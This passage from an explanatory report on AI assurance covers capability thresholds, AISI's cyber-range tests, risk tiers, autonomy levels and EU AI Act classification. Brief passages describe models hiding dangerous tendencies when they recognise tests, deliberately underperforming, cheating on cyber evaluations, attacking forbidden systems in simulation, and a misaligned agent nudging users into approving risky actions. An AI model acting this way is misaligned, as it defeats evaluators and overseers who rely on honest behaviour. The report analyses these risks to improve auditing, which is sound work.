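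OpenAI did not tie its November pilot with outside assessors to the Critical rating, so under the 2025 framework a future model could reach Critical without a comparable outside assessment.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework sets CCLs for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Its approach to the risk that a model might resist human control is more exploratory. This version adds harmful manipulation and no longer includes an earlier category for autonomy. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its own framework five months before, so of the two companies, only Google DeepMind had a threshold that a highly manipulative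 model could cross.

Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches a CCL. An alert leads to a response plan that includes security against theft and safeguards on use. Before a public release, internal bodies review a safety case, the structured argument that auditors also ask for at AAL-2. For some AI research abilities, the review also covers large internal deployments. Outside evaluators may contribute evidence, but the company makes the decision.

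Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In 2023 an ASL described both a class of models and the safeguards they needed. Since 2024 Anthropic has used capability thresholds to describe what a model can do and ASLs to describe the safeguards around it. "An ASL-3 model" is now shorthand for a model that runs under ASL-3 safeguards, so the number doesn't measure the model's ability. It isn't an assurance level either, since a company can apply strict safeguards without anyone outside checking whether they work.

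In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model crossed the relevant threshold for weapons, because it could no longer rule that out. OpenAI similarly tightened controls in August 2026 on a model that might be Critical. In both cases weak assurance about capability led to stronger safeguards, which is a sensible default when further testing would take months.

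Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It dropped its commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready, and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular Risk Reports. Outside experts are to review these reports, with few or no redactions, in some circumstances that depend partly on how capable the models are. Of the three policies, this one comes closest to making who checks a claim depend on capability. METR's doubts about Anthropic's own grade for AI research show why outside review matters. But the policy specifies a kind of reviewer rather than an assurance level, and a review of a written report could fall well short of AAL-2.

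### One classification in full: Zero Energy

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, an independent test of Astra's cyber abilities. It reports results from AISI's hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or models can practise attacks. Earlier in the year, AISI had used an easier range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32 steps of the attack on this network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

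The difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones that matters for classification is whether the designers planted a route to the goal. They did in The Last Ones, the older range, so a model could succeed by finding that route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy tests whether a model can discover an attack path in a network that has passed a security design review and has no intentional way in.

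*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate zones for corporate work, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and attack-detection software on each machine. The model started on a computer connected to the network, but without a login to any of the zones. AISI gave it only its objective, which was to recover the scrambled password of the research zone's main administrator.

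| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved none | – | – |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run is missing because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. The five-hour time in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) is far below the median, so it is not typical.

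GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this range. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. This calculation treats the runs as independent and applies only to this network.

Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

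A misconfigured router in the range made the task easier than AISI intended. It let a model disguise its connections as traffic from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a complete attack from outside. But the misconfiguration probably doesn't explain the success, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same router, and the newer models still had to take over the research zone once they could reach it.

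Other conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to the attack. One Windows defence was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security patches. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. However, AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model could have improved the results.

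AISI concludes that the two models could compromise a more secure network without human help, and that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April. The results are consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra. They best fit the second part of the definition, since the models devised new attacks on a hardened network from a single high-level goal. They provide less evidence for the first part, which concerns unknown flaws in many real critical systems. OpenAI requires only one of the two parts for a Critical rating, and its own browser and operating system tests are relevant to the first. One could question whether the network was "hardened", given the router error and the missing defenders, but two assessors using different tests obtained compatible results, which is stronger evidence than either set of tests alone.

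The rating is still a finding about capability. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, so it could not measure how well the public product resists misuse. Citing Zero Energy as proof that the released product is unsafe would therefore be an abstraction error. A vendor who builds the hiring assistant on Astra is using a model rated Critical, but the assistant may have no tools for carrying out an attack.

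### Tiers by expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines tiers by expected harm instead of capability. Each tier determines in advance how people will respond. A tier might cover all systems with a certain chance of causing a certain amount of damage. The legal tiers that apply to the hiring assistant are different and depend mainly on its intended purpose.

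Suppose a model could help an attacker cause $10 billion of damage. In one deployment, strict access controls keep the chance of such an attack at 0.1% a year, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. In another, the chance is 5% and the expected loss is $500 million a year. The two deployments could fall into different tiers, although the model's capability level is the same. Caputo and colleagues would show likelihood and severity separately in a grid, so that a frequent small harm and a rare disaster with the same expected loss do not look alike.

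Capability tests are relatively simple to run and avoid difficult guesses about likelihood. But a model may be much stronger at some tasks than others, and a test that misses its strengths gives only a lower bound on what it can do. A capability grade also leaves out how determined attackers are and what happens if a safeguard fails. Governments may have to supply some of this information, since AI companies are poorly placed to survey terrorist groups.

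Astra's refusal rate is not enough to estimate the chance of severe harm. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests where people tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals. An assessor would also need to know how many attackers will try, how often the other safeguards stop them, and what they can do with a successful answer. For loss of control over an AI system, the range of possible outcomes is so wide that, according to the memo, it is doubtful anyone can yet estimate severity well.

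When numerical estimates would be too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues recommend working through harmful scenarios, and using capability tiers only if scenarios fail too. This order seems right in principle, but companies have mostly stayed with capability tiers, which at least let outsiders check whether a model can do a specified task.

The memo also connects tiers to evidence more directly than the company thresholds do. Its tiers include safety buffers, margins that keep a borderline system from being placed in too low a tier. The buffers should be larger when measurement error is greater and in higher tiers, where developers should also face "higher burdens of proof" before shrinking them. Caputo and colleagues call for outside auditing or reporting to verify that safeguards have reduced the risk, though they do not set a depth of audit for each tier. They also argue that governments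 and public deliberation should decide how much risk is acceptable, because competition gives companies a reason to cut corners.

### How capability changes the value of evidence

The main reason to ask for more assurance about more capable models is that a mistaken conclusion about them can do more harm. If an auditor wrongly approves the safeguards on a model that cannot hack, little harm results, but the same mistake about a Critical model could cause severe harm. The expected loss from an error is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the harm that would result. If that harm grows tenfold, the chance of error has to fall to a tenth of its previous value to keep the expected loss constant.

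Greater capability can also weaken the evidence. A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well only during tests. A model that can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning leaves less for an auditor to read, so gray-box access that once revealed a model's plan might reveal only its answer.

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. The test would expose the tendency 90% of the time, and a safe model always passes. A clean result lowers the chance that the tendency is present to about 2%. But if the model recognises half of such tests and hides the tendency in them, the test exposes it only 45% of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance only to about 12%, although the auditor did the same work with the same access.

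A success is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a failure is that it lacks one. A model that breaks into the Zero Energy network has shown that it can breach at least that network. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had too little time, unsuitable tools or a reason to underperform. OpenAI's framework addresses deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, by requiring either a test method that overcomes it or a "conservative upper bound" on what the model could do. Using an upper bound leads to stronger safeguards when the evidence is poor, but somebody still has to judge how high to set it.

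Even an apparently good score may need checking. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting a fault in the test may have shown real skill, but perhaps not the skill the test was meant to measure. In one set of simulated tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack forbidden systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Better training may well explain the difference, but an auditor would still want to know whether Astra could tell the simulation from real work.

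A more capable model calls for a smaller chance of error, but each test may reduce that chance by less than it did for an older model. Auditors may therefore need deeper access and more varied methods just to be as confident as they were in the older model.

### Training compute as a proxy

Computing power offers a rough estimate of capability before anyone can test the model. Developers count training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

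training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Larger models trained on more data have tended to perform better in a fairly predictable way, which is why some laws use a compute threshold to decide which models receive extra scrutiny.

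Gains from later training are one reason the relationship has weakened. Better data and training methods can also produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, and a small model can learn from the answers of a large one. Caputo and colleagues add that the usual predictions fit poorly for models specialised for fields such as biology.

The training figure also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model that generates 100,000 tokens before answering uses about a thousand times as much computation as one that answers in 100. AISI found that raising the compute limit during a test changes the measured capability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Evaluators should therefore report the compute budget with each capability result. Failing a task after $10 of computing is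 a different result from failing it after $1,000, and a well-funded attacker may spend more than either amount.

Compute remains useful at the start of a project, when there is no finished model to examine. Caputo and colleagues would use it, together with data and model design, to forecast a preliminary tier before training begins. Some protections are needed before test results are available, because a thief could steal the weights during training. The developer can test the model at intervals and correct the forecast if the model turns out to be more capable than expected.

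## Finding the autonomy level of a deployment

An employer can raise the hiring assistant's autonomy in an afternoon without changing its model. To find the autonomy level, an assessor therefore has to check which actions the software can take in that deployment, who approves them, and whether the approvers read what they are approving.

### From underwater machines to AI agents

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in a 1978 report on remotely controlled underwater machines. At the first level, a person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At the tenth, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. Zheng and colleagues still recommend the scale to organisations that want to refine the boundaries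 between levels.

The most widely known scale is for cars. SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, first issued it in 2014. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a revised version, grades each driving feature by how it divides the work between machine and person. Level 0 means no automation, and the others run as follows:

- Level 1: the feature steers or controls speed, but not both
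- Level 2: it does both while the driver watches the road
- Level 3: it does all the driving, but a person must take over when asked
- Level 4: it does all the driving and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails
- Level 5: it does the same wherever a typical driver could manage

Levels 1 to 4 apply only in the conditions the manufacturer designed the feature for, such as motorways or low speeds. A full description therefore includes both the level and those conditions.

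The levels imply very little about safety. SAE International states that they impose no requirements and carry no judgement of performance. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4, but this does not mean it is unsafe. A higher level does not mean better technology either. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. An early summary of the standard, *Automated Driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal".

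SAE International also regards the levels as assigned rather than measured, because it knows of no practical set of tests that could conclusively verify a level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. A Level 3 feature therefore remains at Level 3 even if the person in the car falls asleep and can no longer take over. An assessor who needs to know how the car is being used has to find that out separately.

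Others have added a link between autonomy levels and safety checks. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), who heads the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, values the car levels because validation and oversight can increase with them. Reavis proposes six similar levels for AI agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions. An agent that needs approval for every action might require a business owner's permission and a yearly review. One that acts across a broad scope with minimal supervision might require an executive's permission and a weekly review. Defence control categories and aviation AI levels also help set how rigorous the checks must be. In each case, the link is a separate mapping and not part of the level itself.

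### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by how far its developers designed it to work without its user. The paper illustrates every level with the same example, an agent asked to help its user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises pages on request |
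| L2 | Collaborator | The two share the tasks, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, asking the user for advice and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it needs something like a password or a yes to a consequential step |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can watch the logs or switch it off |

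The model, the tools and the computer are the same in all five versions. Only the user's part changes.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Counting an agent's tools therefore does not measure its autonomy.

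*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the scale to 30 agents on the market, using public information and correspondence with developers. Most of the agents covered a range of levels. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ran from L2 to L4, depending on the task. Browser agents, which operate websites for the user, were mostly at L4 or L5. With products for building business agents, the customer often worked with the software at L1 or L2 while designing an agent, which then ran at L3 to L5 once an event such as a new email triggered it. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, so these levels describe documented designs. Even so, they show that a whole product is too broad a unit for assessing autonomy.

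### Does autonomy follow from capability?

If autonomy simply rose with capability, an assessor could grade the model without examining the deployment. People usually cite *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, for the disputed view that it does. The paper, which also supplied the general capability scale, defines six autonomy levels, from no AI to AI as a fully autonomous agent, and matches each to the capability that would make it workable. For example, it considers AI likely to succeed as a consultant once a system reaches the Expert grade on a narrow task or the Emerging grade in general ability. (The consultant here is the AI, whereas at Feng and colleagues' L3 it is the user.) Full autonomy would probably need general ability near the top of the scale.

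The best argument for this side is that safe autonomy depends partly on ability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a scale by Mirsky on which an L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks, while an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person. An employer can tell the hiring assistant to escalate unusual applications, but this achieves little if the model cannot recognise them. People also have a reason to intervene less when a system is more capable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that from August to December 2025, the success rate of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, doubled on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

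Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, and they can let a weaker agent run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Anthropic's data on Claude Code also support this view. The 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at new model releases that one would expect if capability alone drove it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine autonomy in practice.

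The two sides are closer than they appear. Morris and colleagues write that capability "unlocks" ways of working but does not determine them, and that a lower autonomy level may suit a task even when a higher one is possible. They give the example of driving tests, where a car with no automation would still be useful even after cars can drive themselves.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines it as a capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it a kind of capability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that some definitions refer to the absence of human oversight and others to the ability to act in a complex environment. It proposes separate levels for supervision and for ability.

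Grading autonomy separately from capability is safer for assurance. Capability helps predict whether an agent will do well alone, but people can still deploy a poor agent without supervision. A hiring assistant that misreads foreign qualifications and rejects applicants without review would score modestly on a capability scale, yet it could do more harm than a better model that only advises. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risk increases as user input decreases, which is a reason to grade supervision even when the capability level is already known.

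### Certificates that cap autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, issued by a third party, that states the highest level at which an agent may operate given its model, prompts, tools and environment. It therefore ties assurance directly to an autonomy level. A certificate for the hiring assistant might support the claim that it operates at L3 or below with these tools and in this employer's recruitment software.

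The issuer of an autonomy certificate could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, similar to a safety case, that the agent stays at or below the stated autonomy level. The issuer would then run private evaluations and grant the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it, though a minor change could go through a quicker review.

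Evaluators would also use the level to decide what to focus on in testing. They might examine long-term planning more rigorously for agents at L4 or L5, and concentrate on when and how the agent asks for help at L2 or L3. An L3 certificate could support a wider safety case, since an agent that reliably consults its user gives the user a chance to prevent a mistake. But Feng and colleagues do not specify how confident the issuer must be, so two L3 certificates could rest on very different amounts of evidence.

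"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator chooses a pass mark, perhaps 90% of a set of tasks, and first runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is at L5. If it fails, a standby user, who may be a person or another AI system, offers approvals and rejections in the next round. If it keeps failing, the user offers advice, then closer collaboration. The agent's level is the one that matches the help it needed to pass. Reaching L1 takes five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect.

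This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is a design decision. If an employer lets a weak assistant reject applicants without supervision, but the assistant passes the evaluation only with constant help, it receives L1 or L2, even though its users play no part in the real deployment. A strong assistant that normally asks for advice could receive L5 if it continues when nobody answers.

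A certificate that caps an agent's autonomy needs evidence that the agent stays within the cap. Evaluators could give the agent tasks it is able to finish alone, withhold the approval it is supposed to obtain, and see whether it waits. They could also compare the result with logs from real use. Reavis lists how to verify a claimed autonomy level, and what an audit of it would look like, among the open questions in his proposal.

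### ExxonMobil's rule

The ExxonMobil scheme introduced earlier offers a procedure for choosing an autonomy level. Its two scales run in parallel:

| Number | Capability: what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy: what it may do | Typical failure at this autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or reason simply when called | Perform single tasks that a person starts | An error the same person can correct |
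| 2 | Reason well enough to support decisions | Advise, while people act | Bad advice |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a defined task | Act under supervision | An unwanted action, limited by supervision and reversal |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Act within set limits, without approval of each step | A mistake in the goal or the limits |
| 5 | Run whole operations and adapt | Exercise delegated authority within a policy | A failure of governance |

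The capability grade of the complete system, C, is the ceiling. Reviewers then consider the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable, and which safeguards exist. If the risk is unacceptable, they lower the autonomy and look again. As a rule:

allowed autonomy = the highest level *a* such that *a* ≤ C and the risk at *a* is acceptable

If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation must redesign the application before deploying it. For the hiring assistant at C4, an employer would first consider A4. If unsupervised rejections were too risky, the employer would consider A3, with a recruiter supervising. If it doubted that the recruiter would notice unfair rankings in time to correct them, it would move down to A2.

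The resulting level is a maximum, and an organisation can choose a lower one. Zheng and colleagues leave the meaning of "acceptable" to ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires and decision process, so a company that accepts more risk could apply the same rule to the same agent and arrive at a higher level.

The ceiling may also be too strict for narrow jobs. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system might receive greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their table limits a C1 system to A1 and a C2 system to A2 without exception. A simple image-recognition system that removes damaged bottles from a production line might work safely without a person approving each bottle. Under the table, the factory would have to keep a person involved or exaggerate the system's capability. The airport shuttle example suggests it would be better to judge whether an agent is capable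 enough for its particular task and setting, although Zheng and colleagues' general C level is easier to apply across a large company.

### Two systems in use

The system in ExxonMobil's first example finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. A supervising agent sends each request to one of four specialised agents. Each is at C3 by itself, but together they can take the goal "find and fix data gaps", locate a gap, diagnose its cause and start a repair. Zheng and colleagues therefore grade the whole system at C4; grading only its parts would have been an abstraction error.

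ExxonMobil runs the system at A3. A person monitors the outcomes, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. The main danger is that a repair job fills in missing data incorrectly and corrupts other systems that use the data. Supervised action is acceptable despite this because people can check the output against independent records and undo the repairs. ExxonMobil could also run the system at A2, where the software recommends repairs and people carry them out, and could move between the two levels without reassessing the system's capability.

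The second example helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It searches databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues grade it at C3, because it completes bounded tasks but does not plan open-ended work. The company runs it at A2, and engineers make every consequential decision. Nobody can check all its conclusions against an independent record, and equipment of the wrong size is hard to replace once it is in a well.

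Reversibility and verification depend on each other here. People can undo a bad data repair only if they notice it, and Zheng and colleagues warn that some errors could enter the data unnoticed. An organisation that claims its agent's actions are reversible should therefore be able to say how and how quickly it would detect a bad one. In the oil field, A2 lets an engineer catch a flawed recommendation before anyone acts on it. That protection is only as reliable as the engineer's check, which is hardest when there is no independent answer to compare against.

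All of this is one company's account of its own practice. Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, but they give no error rates, incident counts or comparison with another method. The examples show that reviewers can apply the rule to real systems and give reasons for the result. Zheng and colleagues leave for future work how much grades vary between reviewers.

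### When autonomy varies by action

Most agents need more than one autonomy grade. SAE International deals with this by grading features instead of cars, so one car can have Level 2 motorway assistance and Level 4 automated parking. The same approach works for an agent's actions. Suppose the employer gives the hiring assistant some new permissions:

| Action | Human involvement | Level | Can someone undo it? |
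|---|---|---|---|
| Rank applicants | Recruiter decides whom to invite | A2 | Yes, before the invitations go out |
| Book interviews | Recruiter watches the calendar and can cancel | A3 | Usually |
| Reject applicants below a cut-off score | None for individual cases | A4 | Not fully, once the email has gone |

The assessor should keep the whole list and use the highest level among the consequential actions as the headline, which is A4 for this deployment. An average would hide a small number of high-level actions. If the assistant ranked 500 applicants and rejected five, the rejections would raise the average level per action only from 2 to about 2.02.

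Anthropic's study estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface were irreversible, such as emailing customers, but that would still be 8,000 in a million actions. The study graded each action in isolation, so it could not detect harm that builds up over a sequence of individually minor steps. An assessor should therefore follow some complete tasks from start to finish as well as listing the actions.

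The list should cover what the software is able to do, even if the employer's policy forbids it. Reavis argues that a policy confining an agent to test systems is meaningless if nothing stops the agent from reaching the live ones. If the hiring assistant has permission to send rejection emails and the only safeguard is a written instruction to wait, the assessor should grade that action at A4. The employer can lower the grade by adding a technical block that holds each email until a recruiter releases it.

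Some deployments also change autonomy level while they run. Reavis suggests that when something unusual happens, an agent could drop automatically to a level where every action needs approval. The assessor of such a deployment needs to test the automatic drop and find out who can disable it.

### Approval in name only

An approval step lowers the autonomy level only if the person approving exercises some judgement. If a recruiter accepts every batch of rejections within two seconds, the decision is formally the recruiter's, but in practice the assistant is making it. Recording that action as supervised would set the autonomy level too low, and the employer might then commission too little assurance.

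A high approval rate can hint, but does not prove, that people have stopped reading what they approve, because the agent may propose sensible actions most of the time. Two secondary accounts of Anthropic's data on its coding agent both give high rates. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate at 93%, while *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) gives 97% for individual commands.

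Suppose the hiring assistant proposes 1,000 rejections and 30 of them are wrong. A careful recruiter who overturns exactly those 30 and a careless one who overturns 30 at random both approve 97%, but the careless one catches only about one of the mistakes on average. To tell them apart, an assessor could mix known errors into the queue and count how many the recruiter finds. The assessor could also check how long each decision takes, and whether the recruiter can see the application and has the authority to overrule the assistant.

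Feng and colleagues also warn that a misaligned L4 agent, whose aims conflict with its user's, might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They add that an L4 agent that can earn money for itself after one simple approval poses a similar risk to an L5 agent, which needs no approval. If the recruiter misses most of the planted errors, the assessor should record that the employer authorised A3 but treat the deployment as A4 when deciding how much assurance it needs.

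Users who approve fewer actions may still oversee the agent closely. In Anthropic's study, experienced users approved fewer actions but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Anthropic, which sells the product, uses this finding to argue against rules that require a person to approve every action. Its evidence comes mostly from software development, where people can test code before releasing it. A recruiter who interrupts the hiring assistant after it has emailed a rejection is too late, so real approval before the email is sent is worth the delay.

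## Finding the regulatory risk tier and the checking it requires

The hiring assistant stays in the high-risk tier of the EU's AI Act even if a recruiter has to approve every rejection email before it is sent. For most high-risk systems, the Act leaves the checking to the company that built the system and does not require an outside body to inspect it before it goes on sale.

### Sorting a system under the AI Act

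The European Commission's 2021 proposal graded AI systems by risk. The European Parliament says that it and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as those from OpenAI and Google. A system and the model inside it therefore need separate classifications.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act. With the new dates, the test for a system runs as follows:

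| Step | Question | If yes | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does it do something on the list of prohibited practices? | Nobody may sell it or use it that way | February 2025, with two additions from 2 December 2026 |
| 2 | Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that product law already sends to an outside body for assessment? | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| 3 | Is its intended purpose on the list in Annex III? | High-risk, unless an exemption applies | 2 December 2027 |
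| 4 | Does it talk to people, generate or alter content, or read emotions or biometric traits? | Someone must tell the people affected | 2 August 2026 |
| 5 | None of these? | Almost no duties under the Act | – |

Step 4 applies to high-risk systems as well, so one product can have both sets of duties.

The prohibited practices include building face-recognition databases from photographs scraped off the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission counts recruitment as part of work here, so a vendor that added emotion detection to video interviews could move the hiring assistant from high-risk to prohibited. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes two additions to the prohibited practices, which concern child sexual abuse material and sexualised images of real people made without their consent.

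Software that reads medical scans is a typical example of a high-risk product. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It lists specific uses within each area, so software is not high-risk merely because a personnel department uses it.

The amendment moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in products, the date is August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade federation. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. The transparency duties started on time, as the law firm Cobalt stresses. If the hiring assistant chats with applicants, it must already make clear that they are talking to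 an AI system, although the vendor has another year before the high-risk duties begin.

The vendor can use that year to gather evidence. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The vendor needs such data to test its fairness claim, because checking whether rankings disadvantage disabled candidates requires knowing which candidates are disabled. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* adds that certain categories of business get lighter requirements, so a small vendor should check whether it qualifies.

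### The exemption for minor roles

Article 6(3) takes a listed use out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. One way to satisfy this is to have no material influence on the outcome of a decision. At least one of four conditions must hold. In recruitment, they might look like this:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews.
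- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter the recruiter wrote.
- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, for example a recruiter who suddenly marks applicants more harshly, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating applications.

None of these conditions takes a system out of the high-risk tier if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict their performance at work. A tool that ranks named candidates on their career histories almost certainly does this, so the hiring assistant would stay in the high-risk tier even if the vendor could prove that recruiters give its ranking little weight.

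An assessor cannot tell from a system's autonomy level whether it meets the legal test of "material influence". At A2 the assistant only advises, but its advice may determine who gets an interview. A program that files incoming applications by job number overnight, unsupervised, has much more autonomy but probably qualifies for the exemption.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and no outsider has to review its reasoning in advance. The provider must document that reasoning before sale and give the document to the authorities if they ask, and they can overrule the decision. A provider that wrongly exempts its product also skips the conformity assessment that might have exposed the mistake, so a buyer who is told that a listed use is exempt should ask for the document.

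### Models with systemic risk

The second track concerns the company that trained the model. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A model belongs in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used 6 × 10²⁴, which is below this threshold. Doubling its training data would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

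The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

| Kind of evidence | Criteria in Annex XIII |
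|---|---|
| Size | Number of parameters; quality or size of the training data; training compute |
| Ability | Kinds of input and output; results on benchmarks, including how many tasks the model can do, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and its tools |
| Reach | Effect on the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users; number of registered end users |

The annex gives no weights or formula, so two officials could apply it to the same model and disagree. But this discretion could also let the Commission designate a specialised biology model that a compute threshold would miss, because the annex mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. The model would still have to be general-purpose. "Most advanced" is a moving standard, like the one-year rule that Brundage and colleagues proposed, but the 10²⁵ figure is fixed until the Commission changes it, so developers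 have a predictable threshold.

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that the rules on models became enforceable in August 2026. Developers had already had to follow them for a year, but the Commission could not fine developers until then.

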